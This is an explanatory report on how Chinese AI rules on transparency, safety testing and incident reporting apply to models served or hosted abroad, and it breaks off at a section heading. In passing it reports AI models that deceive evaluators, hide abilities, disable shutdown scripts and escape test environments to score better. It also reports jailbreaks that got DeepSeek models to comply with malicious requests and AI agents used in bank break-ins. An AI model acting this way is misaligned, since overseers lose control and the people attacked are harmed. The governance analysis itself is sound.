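# Transparency, Safety and Incident-Reporting Duties for AI Models Hosted in China and Used Abroad

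## What does it mean for a model to be hosted in China and used abroad?

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and people and firms in many other countries use them. Some use an app whose servers are in mainland China. Others use the same model on a server in Frankfurt or Virginia, or through an American company's customer-service software without knowing where the model came from. The law treats these cases differently. Whether a user in Berlin has a right to know how the model works, and whether an authority learns when something goes wrong, depends largely on where the model runs and who runs it.

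### Service from China, overseas hosting and open weights

In a service from China, the model runs on servers in mainland China, and users reach it through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model that someone else runs. Overseas hosting means the model runs on servers outside China, operated by its Chinese developer or another company. Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, published so that anyone can download and run it. Overseas hosting and open weights overlap, since an American cloud firm can download a Chinese model and sell access to it.

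| Who runs the model | Who holds the logs | Who can patch it or switch it off | Who would probably see an incident first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer, in China | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it is watching; otherwise a customer, a victim or an outside researcher |
| The Chinese developer, overseas | The developer, in the region the customer chose | The developer | The developer or the customer |
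| Another company, overseas | That company | That company, for its own copy | That company or its customers |
| The user, with downloaded weights | The user | The user, for its own copy | The user or a victim |

DeepSeek's chatbot is a clear example of service from China. DeepSeek (2026) names its Hangzhou company in its privacy policy as the data controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and tells users that it collects, processes and stores their data in China. Besides conversations, it logs data that an investigator would want after an incident. The company's list, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, includes device model, operating system, IP address, crash reports and performance logs.

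The arrangement is more complicated for a foreign firm that builds its own product on the API. The terms that DeepSeek (2025) sets for such customers let it change, suspend or end the service, and close without prior notice the account of a customer who breaks the rules. The customer is responsible for the finished product and must set up its own monitoring, warning and emergency measures and manage how its end users behave. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover those end users. If DeepSeek suspects illegal activity, it keeps the records and reports to "the competent authorities", but the terms do not name a country. Mainland Chinese law governs the contract, and lawsuits go to the court for the Hangzhou company's registered office. This arrangement splits the evidence of a problem between the foreign firm, which sees its users' complaints, and DeepSeek, which sees the API traffic.

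A company that holds the logs won't necessarily be the first to notice a problem. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz documented a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, containing more than a million lines of chat histories and API secrets (Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*).

Alibaba runs its models both in China and overseas, and a model "hosted in Frankfurt" may process requests outside the EU. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes* distinguishes the region, where Alibaba stores requests and answers, from the deployment scope, where the model does its computing. A customer in the Frankfurt region can confine the computing to the EU or choose the global scope, which draws on a larger pool of machines. In a March 2026 table of deployment modes, Alibaba Cloud also offered an "International" mode that stores data in Singapore and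 computes anywhere except mainland China. It made customers responsible for ensuring that the cross-border processing was legal.

When another company hosts a Chinese developer's model, the developer has little role in running it. OpenRouter is an American marketplace that passes requests through a single API to models from dozens of developers. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 131 firms ran models on the platform in 2026, up from 78. Several of these firms often serve the same model. Each decides when to install a new version, and if one discovers a flaw, the others may not learn of it, let alone the developer in China.

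Chinese developers have the least contact with users abroad who download a model's weights and run it themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports, citing a congressional investigation, that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them. Without contracts, a developer has no customer list and so no obvious place to send a security warning. It can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Even a willing user can be slow to replace a model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

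Nobody can recall weights after publication. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that once people have modified the files and passed them along, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says a firm can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing the model's origin.

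Running a model locally keeps prompts on the user's own servers instead of sending them to China, but the model's weaknesses remain because they are in the weights. Christakis cites tests of locally run DeepSeek models that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in October 2025. When testers used well-known tricks for getting round a model's refusals, the DeepSeek models complied with 94 to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12% for American reference models. DeepSeek has since replaced those models, so the percentages are dated, but any weaknesses in newer models would also carry over to local copies.

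### How much foreign use there is

The most recent figures come from OpenRouter, which handled 210 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones accounted for 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. A year earlier, OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one of its nine most-used models was Chinese.

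According to OpenRouter data reported by two Chinese news sites, American companies on the platform sent about 58% of their tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, three times the share in mid-January (华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*). Among open-weight models, seven Chinese developers together accounted for 83% of the tokens (凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026)). But OpenRouter found that models with unpublished weights still accounted for nearly three quarters of all spending.

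These numbers do not measure global market share. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own APIs, other cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. The bigger gap for legal purposes is that a count of tokens by model does not show where the model ran. A billion DeepSeek tokens may have passed through a server in China or through an American host that has never dealt with DeepSeek.

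Downloads are even harder to interpret. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), which collected these figures, warns that no central source has the full picture, because anyone with enough computing power can run an open model. Spending is also a poor guide to use. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing, yet IANS reports that Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

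### What ties a law to a model

A law applies to a company through some connection that the law itself names. When the company or its conduct is outside the state's territory, lawyers speak of extraterritorial reach. Five connections, or hooks, matter for Chinese models:

- Where the provider is established. China can regulate a Hangzhou company as one of its own, whoever the customers are. A foreign authority has an easier time if the company has a subsidiary on its soil.
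- Where the servers stand. China's Cybersecurity Law covers networks that companies operate inside the country, even if every user is abroad. By the same logic, Alibaba's machines in Frankfurt are within reach of German authorities.
- Where the company offers the service. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies with no European office if they offer services to people in the Union. China's main rules on generative AI also use this hook, and there it works the other way, because they govern services to the public in mainland China.
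- Where someone uses the output. The EU AI Act extends to providers outside the Union when the output of their AI system is used inside it.
- Whose data the company processes. California's law on data breaches, for example, requires notice to affected residents of the state.

One request can involve several legal grounds for regulation at once. Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* reports on a talk by the Chinese lawyer Gu Zhaoqin, who describes a hybrid set-up in which a company keeps its knowledge base in the customer's country and sends the questions to a model elsewhere. Foreign regulators ask where the company stores the data, where it trained the model, and whether data leaves the country while the model computes its answer. In a hybrid set-up, the answers can involve three different places.

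Relying on the wrong legal provision can weaken a case. Several European data protection authorities, including Berlin's, objected that DeepSeek was "transferring" personal data to China, which brings in the GDPR's chapter on transfers. Christakis thinks this is probably a mistake. DeepSeek has no European office that exports the data. It collects the data directly from users, and under EU guidelines the transfer chapter does not apply to direct collection. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including its rules on legal basis, information for users and security, and the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. DeepSeek at first claimed that EU law did not apply to it at all, but every authority that considered this claim rejected it. DeepSeek now names the firm Prighter as its representative for the EU and the UK.

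Even when an authority has a legal basis for jurisdiction, that gives it only a legal claim and doesn't ensure that a company abroad will comply. Christakis argues that the GDPR's reach abroad depends on companies wanting to keep their European customers. DeepSeek kept growing elsewhere after Italy banned it.

### Kinds of duty and kinds of rule

Transparency duties require a company to routinely disclose information such as the fact that the user is talking to a machine, what data the model was trained on and how it performed in safety tests. The company may have to disclose this to users, business customers, the public or only a regulator. Safety architecture means the technical and organisational safeguards around a model, such as testing, filters, monitoring, access limits, emergency plans and the power to shut it down. Incident-reporting duties apply after an incident and usually set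 a deadline for telling an authority or the people affected.

An incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or is itself breached, but each law defines the term differently. A law written for failures of security around the model, such as a leak of stored chats, may not cover a break-in that an AI agent carries out, since the break-in may involve no fault in the developer's systems.

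Publishing a model's weights also affects the three kinds of duty differently. Documentation can be distributed with the files. Filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers, and the refusals trained into the weights can be removed. The House Homeland Security Committee says that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's most capable open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Incident reporting suffers most because a developer cannot report incidents it has no way of seeing.

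How binding each of these duties is depends on the type of text that contains it. Companies must follow binding law from the date it applies, which may be long after its adoption, and an authority can penalise those that don't. A draft imposes no duties, though companies often prepare for one. A recommended standard, labelled GB/T in China, describes good practice, while a mandatory standard is labelled GB. Companies may lawfully depart from a recommended standard, but a regulator can use it as a checklist when deciding whether to let a service launch. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise, which no regulator can enforce unless another law, such as one on misleading advertising, applies to it.

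Some proposals have not even reached the draft stage. At a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of control over open models. Basic models would need only a regulatory filing, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and developers would in principle not publish models that bear on national security. Cheung and Wang found that the idea was gaining support by August but had not yet appeared in legislation.

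### The Chinese authorities

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services and generative AI. It runs the filing system, under which providers complete a safety assessment and then register a generative AI service before offering it to the public in China. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology and telecoms industries and receives reports of software vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers technology export controls, for which it matters whether a company is providing a service or transferring a technology. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes most of China's AI safety standards.

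### An invented example: the Hangzhou developer

The following company and both of its incidents are fictional. They serve as a test case for the rules in every later section.

A developer in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). Training took 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a measure that several laws use to set thresholds for advanced models. The developer serves the model from China to firms in Berlin and California.

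Incident A is a leak of the chat records of 1.2 million users. Of these, 300,000 live in China and 900,000 elsewhere, including 50,000 in the EU. Nearly all the grounds for applying a country's law are present: a Chinese company, servers in China, a service offered in Germany and California, and the data of people in many countries. The developer holds the logs and is best placed to determine what leaked, but an outsider may find the leak first, as happened with DeepSeek's exposed database.

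In Incident B, an AI agent built on the developer's API breaks into the systems of a German company. The break-in affects nobody in China, so the only Chinese connections are the provider and its servers.

Incident B closely resembles a real case. In autumn 2026 an attacker used AI agents against South Korean banks and other financial firms. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by mid-October the attacks had hit 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records. The American security firm CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker had mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to drive a Chinese-made tool for automated break-ins, along with a Zhipu model and the American Grok 4.6. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) describes police working from 28 IP addresses, most of which served to hide the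 attacker's tracks. In the invented case, the German police would have better records to trace, because the agent runs through the API and every request reaches the developer's servers, but they would have to get those records out of China.

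## Do China's AI transparency rules protect users outside China?

China's AI transparency rules mostly do not protect users outside China. The country's main regulation on generative AI protects the public in mainland China, and a user in Berlin benefits only when a developer offers the same app or model in both places. The labelling rules may reach further, because two of the three regulations they are based on apply according to where a company operates and do not mention where its users are.

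### The scope of the 2023 Measures

The central text is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The measures are binding, although ministries, not the legislature, made them.

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content-generating services "to the public in the [mainland] PRC". The official Chinese phrase is 境内公众, the public within the territory. The article excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such services to that public.

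This test applies regardless of the provider's nationality or the location of its servers. An American chatbot that accepts users in Shanghai falls under the Measures, and if it breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other bodies take technical measures against it. The Measures do not cover a chatbot that runs in Hangzhou but serves only people in Germany.

Lawyers disagree more about the word "public". Data Protection Report's *China finalises its generative AI regulation* (2023) treats companies' use of generative AI as outside the Measures. Luo and Dan (2023), in *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg*, are less sure, noting that the Measures do not define "to the public" and that the limits of the exception for internal business use could be unclear. They also think that a foundation model's developer and the company that offers the model to consumers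 could both count as providers, so long as people in China use the service. The Measures do not specify how the two should divide the compliance work.

### Hard cases

The Measures cover an app that one company offers in both Shanghai and Berlin, but it is unclear whether its Berlin users can rely on them. Article 22 defines a user as any person or organisation that generates content with a generative AI service, without specifying a location, but Article 2 limits the term "generative AI service" to services offered to the public in mainland China. This wording could be read in two ways. If the whole app counts as one service, all its users have the same rights, including the right under Article 18 to complain to the Chinese authorities. If only the service offered in mainland China counts, the Berlin users have no rights under the Measures. The question may matter little for everyday features,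 since a company with a single app has no obvious reason to limit its complaints form to users in China.

Lawyers largely agree that a separate international version of a service would be exempt. Susan Ning, head of the compliance practice at the Chinese law firm King & Wood Mallesons, says in Asian Legal Business' *As Chinese AI apps sweep overseas markets* that the duty to file depends on whether a service can influence opinion among Chinese audiences, and that a service exclusively for foreign users is "theoretically" exempt. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* also treats technology aimed at users abroad as exempt. Gong (2023), in *What You Need to Know About China’s New Generative AI Measures*, reaches the same conclusion but writes only about overseas providers, a description that fits a Singapore subsidiary better than a company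 in Hangzhou.

A developer that relies on the exemption would be wise to exclude users in mainland China. Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, which analysed the April 2023 draft, interpreted the rules as covering any service available to the public in China, wherever it came from.

The exemption has commercial value. *Chinese AI-App Makers Look Overseas for Their Big Break* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that strict domestic regulation and fierce competition were among the main reasons Chinese AI ventures were launching abroad first. Some products therefore reach foreign users without having gone through the Chinese review.

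The audience test also applies to an API sold only to foreign firms. Article 22 expressly counts companies that provide generative AI "through programmable interfaces" as providers, and Gong concludes that a company could be a provider even if it only gives others access through an API. But when the invented Hangzhou developer sells API access to a Berlin firm whose customers are all in Germany, neither company offers anything to the mainland public. If the Berlin firm opens its product to people in China, it becomes an overseas provider under Article 20, and on Luo and Dan's reading the developer may be answerable too.

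Inside China, the authorities track which companies build public services on models that already have a filing. Guangzhou's municipal guide to algorithm and model filing describes a separate registration for these companies. The Berlin firm does not have to register as long as its product stays out of China, so the Chinese regulator may never learn that the product exists.

The rules are least clear about published model weights. The Future of Privacy Forum asked in 2023 whether the draft covered an open-source model that anyone could download, and the final text doesn't mention such models. Article 2 excludes developing AI without offering a service to the mainland public, so a company that only publishes files has a good argument that the rules don't apply to it. However, Article 22 also covers services provided by "other means", and Luo and Dan count model developers as possible providers.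 The answer makes little difference to a foreign user, because whoever runs the downloaded copy in Virginia provides that service, and it isn't offered to the public in China.

### What the regulator learns and what the public can read

Even for users in China, the Measures require little public disclosure. Article 4 requires providers to take effective steps to make their services more transparent, but does not specify any document they must produce. Article 10 requires them to publish which users, occasions and purposes their services are meant for, and Article 15 requires them to publish how they handle complaints and how quickly they will respond. No article requires them to publish a summary of their training data, the results of safety tests or a list of known weaknesses.

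The regulator learns much more, mainly through the filing. Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The older regulation that explains this phrase starts with forums, blogs and chat rooms, but 王 and 杨, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, advise companies to assume that any service providing information to the public may qualify. 刘, 段 and colleagues (2026), in *AI企业出海（二）*, a guide for Chinese AI companies expanding abroad, also include public tools that generate text, images, code, audio or video.

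A company with a public chatbot usually needs two filings, one for the model and one for the algorithm. For the model filing, the provincial office of the CAC checks the documents and tests the model's safety under standards described in the next section. The national CAC then makes the final decision and publishes the result. The algorithm filing is due within ten working days of launching the service. In it, the company submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety, and a separate text that it proposes to make public.

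By February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed the model filing, according to 刘 and colleagues. The CAC's public list gives a service's filing number but not its assessment. A foreign customer can use the list to check that a model has passed a Chinese review, but not to find out how the model performed or whether anybody tested it for the customer's own purpose, such as handling insurance claims in German.

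Article 19 also requires a provider, when the authorities inspect its service, to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, the rules its staff used to label the data, and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give the inspectors technical support and data. The inspectors must keep commercial secrets and personal information confidential and may not unlawfully pass them on.

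| Information | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users, occasions and purposes | Can read the published statement | A published statement |
| Complaints procedure and response times | Can read the published rules | Published rules |
| Filing | The application and its supporting documents | The filing number and a short public entry |
| Algorithm self-assessment | The full report | No right to see it |
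| Training data and workings of the algorithm | An explanation during an inspection | No right to an explanation |
| Method of labelling AI-generated content | Documents submitted with the filing | A description in the user agreement |

A stock market listing can make more information public. 刘 and colleagues describe publicly available letters in which China's securities regulator questioned AI companies that wanted to go public. It asked Zhipu about the scale of its training data and whether the sources were lawful. Investors abroad can read these exchanges as easily as those in China, but the exchanges exist only for companies that seek a listing, and they serve investors, whose concerns may differ from those of users.

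In Incident B, an agent using the developer's API breaks into a German company. The Measures give the Berlin firm very little protection. It can read what the developer says its Chinese service is for and look up its filing number, but it cannot require the developer to explain how the model works. The CAC's power under Article 19 covers services to the mainland public, so if the developer sold the API only abroad, the CAC would need authority under another law.

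The Measures also have few penalties of their own. Gong notes that the draft contained a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, which the final version dropped. Article 21 refers to the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can issue a warning, order the company to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

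### Labels on AI-generated content

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have been in force since 1 September 2025. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025).

The rules require two kinds of label. A visible label identifies content as AI-generated, for example through a notice beside text, a spoken announcement in audio or a mark on the opening frame of a video. It is compulsory for services that might otherwise mislead the public, such as chatbots, voice cloning and face-swapping. A hidden label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information inside the file. It records that the content is AI-generated, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

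China's labelling rules have no territorial test of their own, so whether a Chinese developer must label content it generates for foreigners depends on three earlier regulations. Under Article 2, the labelling rules apply to online services that fall under any of the three. The 2023 Measures apply only to services with an audience in mainland China. According to 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms covers companies that use such algorithms within China to send information to users. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services, in force since January 2023, apply to anyone who uses deep synthesis technology to provide online information services "within the territory" of China. Deep synthesis includes generating text and answering questions, so the Provisions cover chatbots as well as deepfakes.

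The deep synthesis rules, read literally, apply to a company that runs its model in Hangzhou for customers in Berlin, because it uses the technology inside China. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* also describes them as covering services that use the technology within the country, without a condition about the audience. If that is right, the company has to label the images it makes for its Berlin customers. It would also have to file, because the deep synthesis rules contain their own filing requirement.

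But there are good reasons to doubt the broad reading. When Ning made her statement about exclusively foreign services in late 2024, the deep synthesis rules had been in force for almost two years, yet she still treated a Chinese audience as the deciding factor for filing. The rules also require providers to verify users' identities, and they list phone numbers, identity card numbers, Chinese company registration codes and the national online identity service as ways to do so. The list is open-ended, but drafters who had users abroad in mind would probably have included passports. A developer that wants to be safe can label everything with little effort.

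Even then, the Berlin firm could ask for content without the visible label. Article 9 allows this if the service agreement makes clear that the customer is responsible for labelling and the developer keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception does not cover the hidden label in the file's metadata. The metadata and logs would be more useful to an investigator abroad than a visible label, because they could link a forged video to the service that produced it. But text sent through an API has no file header to hold metadata unless someone saves it in a file that has one.

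Platforms in China must also check for the hidden label when a user posts a file, and warn viewers if they find one or detect other traces of AI. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and, if so, check their labelling documents. These rules don't cover a social network that operates only in Europe, so a video that carries a warning on a Chinese platform can appear there without one.

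### AI companions

In April 2026 the CAC and four other authorities issued rules on human-like AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. Like the 2023 Measures, they apply to services offered to the public within China. Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuous emotional interaction (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, 2026). 贾 and 龙 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, noted that the December 2025 draft did not distinguish between Chinese and foreign providers and could cover a service offered from abroad into China. The draft's wording did not cover services offered from China to users abroad.

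The final rules are narrower than the draft. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that they leave out everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The duty most relevant to disclosure is that providers must intervene when a user is in danger, for example when someone talks about suicide, and contact the person's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation. The rules also ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that providers must also carry out safety assessments and take measures against addiction.

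Under the audience test, these rules don't cover companion apps offered only outside mainland China, so neither the ban on virtual partners for minors nor the duty to alert a guardian applies to them. This can leave American teenagers who use Chinese companies' apps without those protections. Asian Legal Business described Talkie, a chat app from the Chinese company MiniMax, as hugely popular with American teenagers in 2024.

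### Protections that come with a shared model

Some Chinese duties shape the model itself, so they also affect foreign users when the developer uses the same model in both markets. Article 7 of the 2023 Measures requires lawful sources for training data, respect for intellectual property, a legal basis for using personal information, and steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. Article 4 requires measures against discrimination in data selection and training. If a provider discovers that its model produces illegal content, Article 14 requires it to report the content and correct the problem through further training or similar means. A firm in Berlin that uses the same model would also get the correction.

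Users outside China also get restrictions they may not want. Article 4 bars content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A model trained to comply may apply the same limits abroad, for example by refusing to answer a German historian's question.

Protections in the service around the model are less likely to reach users abroad than those trained into the model itself. A developer can provide the complaints office, the safeguards against overuse by children and the notices about intended purposes only with the Chinese version. 刘 and colleagues advise companies to store the data of Chinese and foreign users in physically separate systems, and Ning says leading companies already use several data centres and overseas teams. Separate systems can still run the same model, so foreign users may still benefit from protections added in training. But the Measures don't give foreign customers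 a right to the same model. The developer can release a different version abroad without the training it did for the Chinese review, and the Measures don't require it to tell the customer.

### New rules and draft laws in 2026

The companion rules left the audience test in place, and the other measures of spring 2026 did little for foreign users. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) list a CAC draft on digital humans (virtual characters that look human) and rules on ethics reviews that ten authorities issued on 2 April. According to AI Safety in China, the ethics rules require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees that examine AI projects before they go ahead. Because the duty concerns the research, it may also cover a model intended only for export, but an ethics committee's review is not a disclosure to users.

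A comprehensive AI law could change which AI systems China regulates. In 2023, Data Protection Report described such a law as likely within the year. By April 2026, three groups of scholars had published proposals, the latest from Nanjing University. The 13-page Nanjing draft would leave the details to later regulations. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems whose capacity for "cross-border diffusion" could cause systemic risk. It also sets separate obligations for developers, providers, deployers and users, and gives rights to people affected by AI. Such a law could regulate a powerful model based on its capabilities, even if its developer never offered it to the public in China.

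However, the Nanjing text is an academic proposal. Like the three tiers for open models that Chen Bing suggested to the Supreme People's Court, it has no legal force. Support for legislating was also far from unanimous. AI Safety in China cites two state media articles from that month that argued that conditions were not ripe for a unified AI law and that a systematic one would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

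## What safeguards must a Chinese developer build in?

A Chinese developer must complete a safety assessment before a public launch in mainland China, based on a national standard that mostly covers what the model writes. Risks such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons appear mainly in voluntary guidance. A developer that serves only foreign customers can lawfully skip most of the assessment.

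### The test before launch

China's standards authorities issued GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in April 2025, and it took effect that November. TC260 developed it from a February 2024 technical document. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax among the drafting organisations, so some of the companies tested against the standard also helped to write it.

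The standard is only recommended, but its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants to launch in China will find it hard to ignore.

An appendix describes how to test. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers 31 types of risk, every language the service supports and every kind of output, and updates it at least once a month. Two other banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One holds questions the model should refuse, and the other holds questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive topic.

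The pass marks are:

- At least 90% of answers must be free of all 31 risks. Testers check this twice, once by hand and once with software, each time on at least 1,000 questions.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse.
- It may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should answer.

Suppose the invented Hangzhou developer tests its model for the Chinese market. Staff read 1,000 answers and find a problem in 62, a pass rate of 93.8%. Software checks another 1,000 answers and flags 104, a pass rate of 89.6%. The model fails because both rates must be at least 90%. In the refusal tests, it would also have to decline at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer.

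The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any filter removes or changes an answer, which may explain why it is so low for a public service. Users abroad who get the same model therefore also benefit from the training it needed to pass.

### What the questions cover

The appendix requires at least 50 questions for each type of risk in the first two groups below and at least 20 for each of the other types.

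| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 |

The developer can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. Political and illegal content makes up 35% of the fixed minimum, and discrimination another 40%. The first group includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography, which most countries would want a chatbot to avoid.

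The 31 types don't explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though some overlap with these dangers. For example, instructions for a bomb could count as promoting terrorism, and a catch-all type covers other content that Chinese law prohibits. But the test is of answers to questions, while the harm in Incident B comes from what an agent does over many steps on someone else's network.

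Adding questions about dangerous capabilities would not be enough, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. A risk with 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 would contribute about ten to a random sample of 1,000, so a model could fail all ten and still score 99%. An average score is a reasonable way to measure how often a chatbot produces regional insults, but a poor way to measure whether it will help to make a pathogen, where even one useful answer may be unacceptable.

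### Safeguards around the model

The standard also says developers should sample each data source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They should check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and repeat their internal safety assessment after important updates. They should also keep training systems separate from those that serve users, to prevent leaks and improper access. This separation might have protected the chat records in Incident A, depending on where the leak began.

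The standard offers less for Incident B. It calls for monitoring inputs, but the purpose is to stop attacks on the model, such as malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. Under a separate clause, providers are to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. That clause might catch a clumsy attacker, but the definition of such content comes largely from the same list of risks.

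The clause on APIs would be useful to the Berlin firm. Under it, the documentation should state the service's limitations, summarise the models and algorithms it uses and explain what personal information it collects. The 2023 Measures don't require that much.

It is uncertain how closely developers follow these rules. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter ones, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked adequate routine testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The standard's text already covers backdoors and contaminated data.

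### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 deals with the more dangerous capabilities in a different kind of document, its AI Safety Governance Framework. It has published a new version every September since 2024. The current one, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped draft it under the CAC's guidance.

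The framework creates no legal duties. In the television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as guidance but said regulators can use it as a benchmark when supervising companies.

Version 3.0 sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks lie in the model, its algorithms, its data and the computers it runs on. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment, up to AI escaping human control.

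The inherent risks TC260 lists include models that acquire system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. It also distinguishes cyberattacks that people direct in plain language from those that agents begin themselves while pursuing a legitimate task. Incident B could be either, and the victim may not be able to tell which.

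TC260's list of risks from open weights includes safeguards that can be removed and copies that can't be repaired. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit the safety rules the developer has chosen.

Version 2.0 already covered biological misuse. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its warning that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Version 2.0 recommended keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. For loss of control, it proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations, and a principle that humans keep the final decision.

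Version 3.0 has guidelines for developing a model, building and deploying an application, operating it and using it. Version 2.0 recommended more than 30 measures across the same four stages. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples of these measures. Developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model. Companies that deploy it should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs and watermark the output. Users should be advised not to enter sensitive data or rely too much on AI. CNR reports that under version 3.0, a company's own assessment should be followed by third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

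The biggest change from version 2.0 is the attention to agents. Version 3.0 separately lists the risks of agents and of embodied AI, such as robots. For agents, it covers stolen or excessive permissions, faulty planning, tampered tools and corrupted memory. The longest of its three appendices is a risk management framework for agents. Wen attributes the added attention to the fact that agents now carry out tasks, so their online actions have physical effects.

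Guidance of this kind can become binding rules. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and some of those standards, on labelling, soon took effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks, though it would take more than a grading standard to stop a launch.

### A new benchmark, ethics reviews and the Cybersecurity Law

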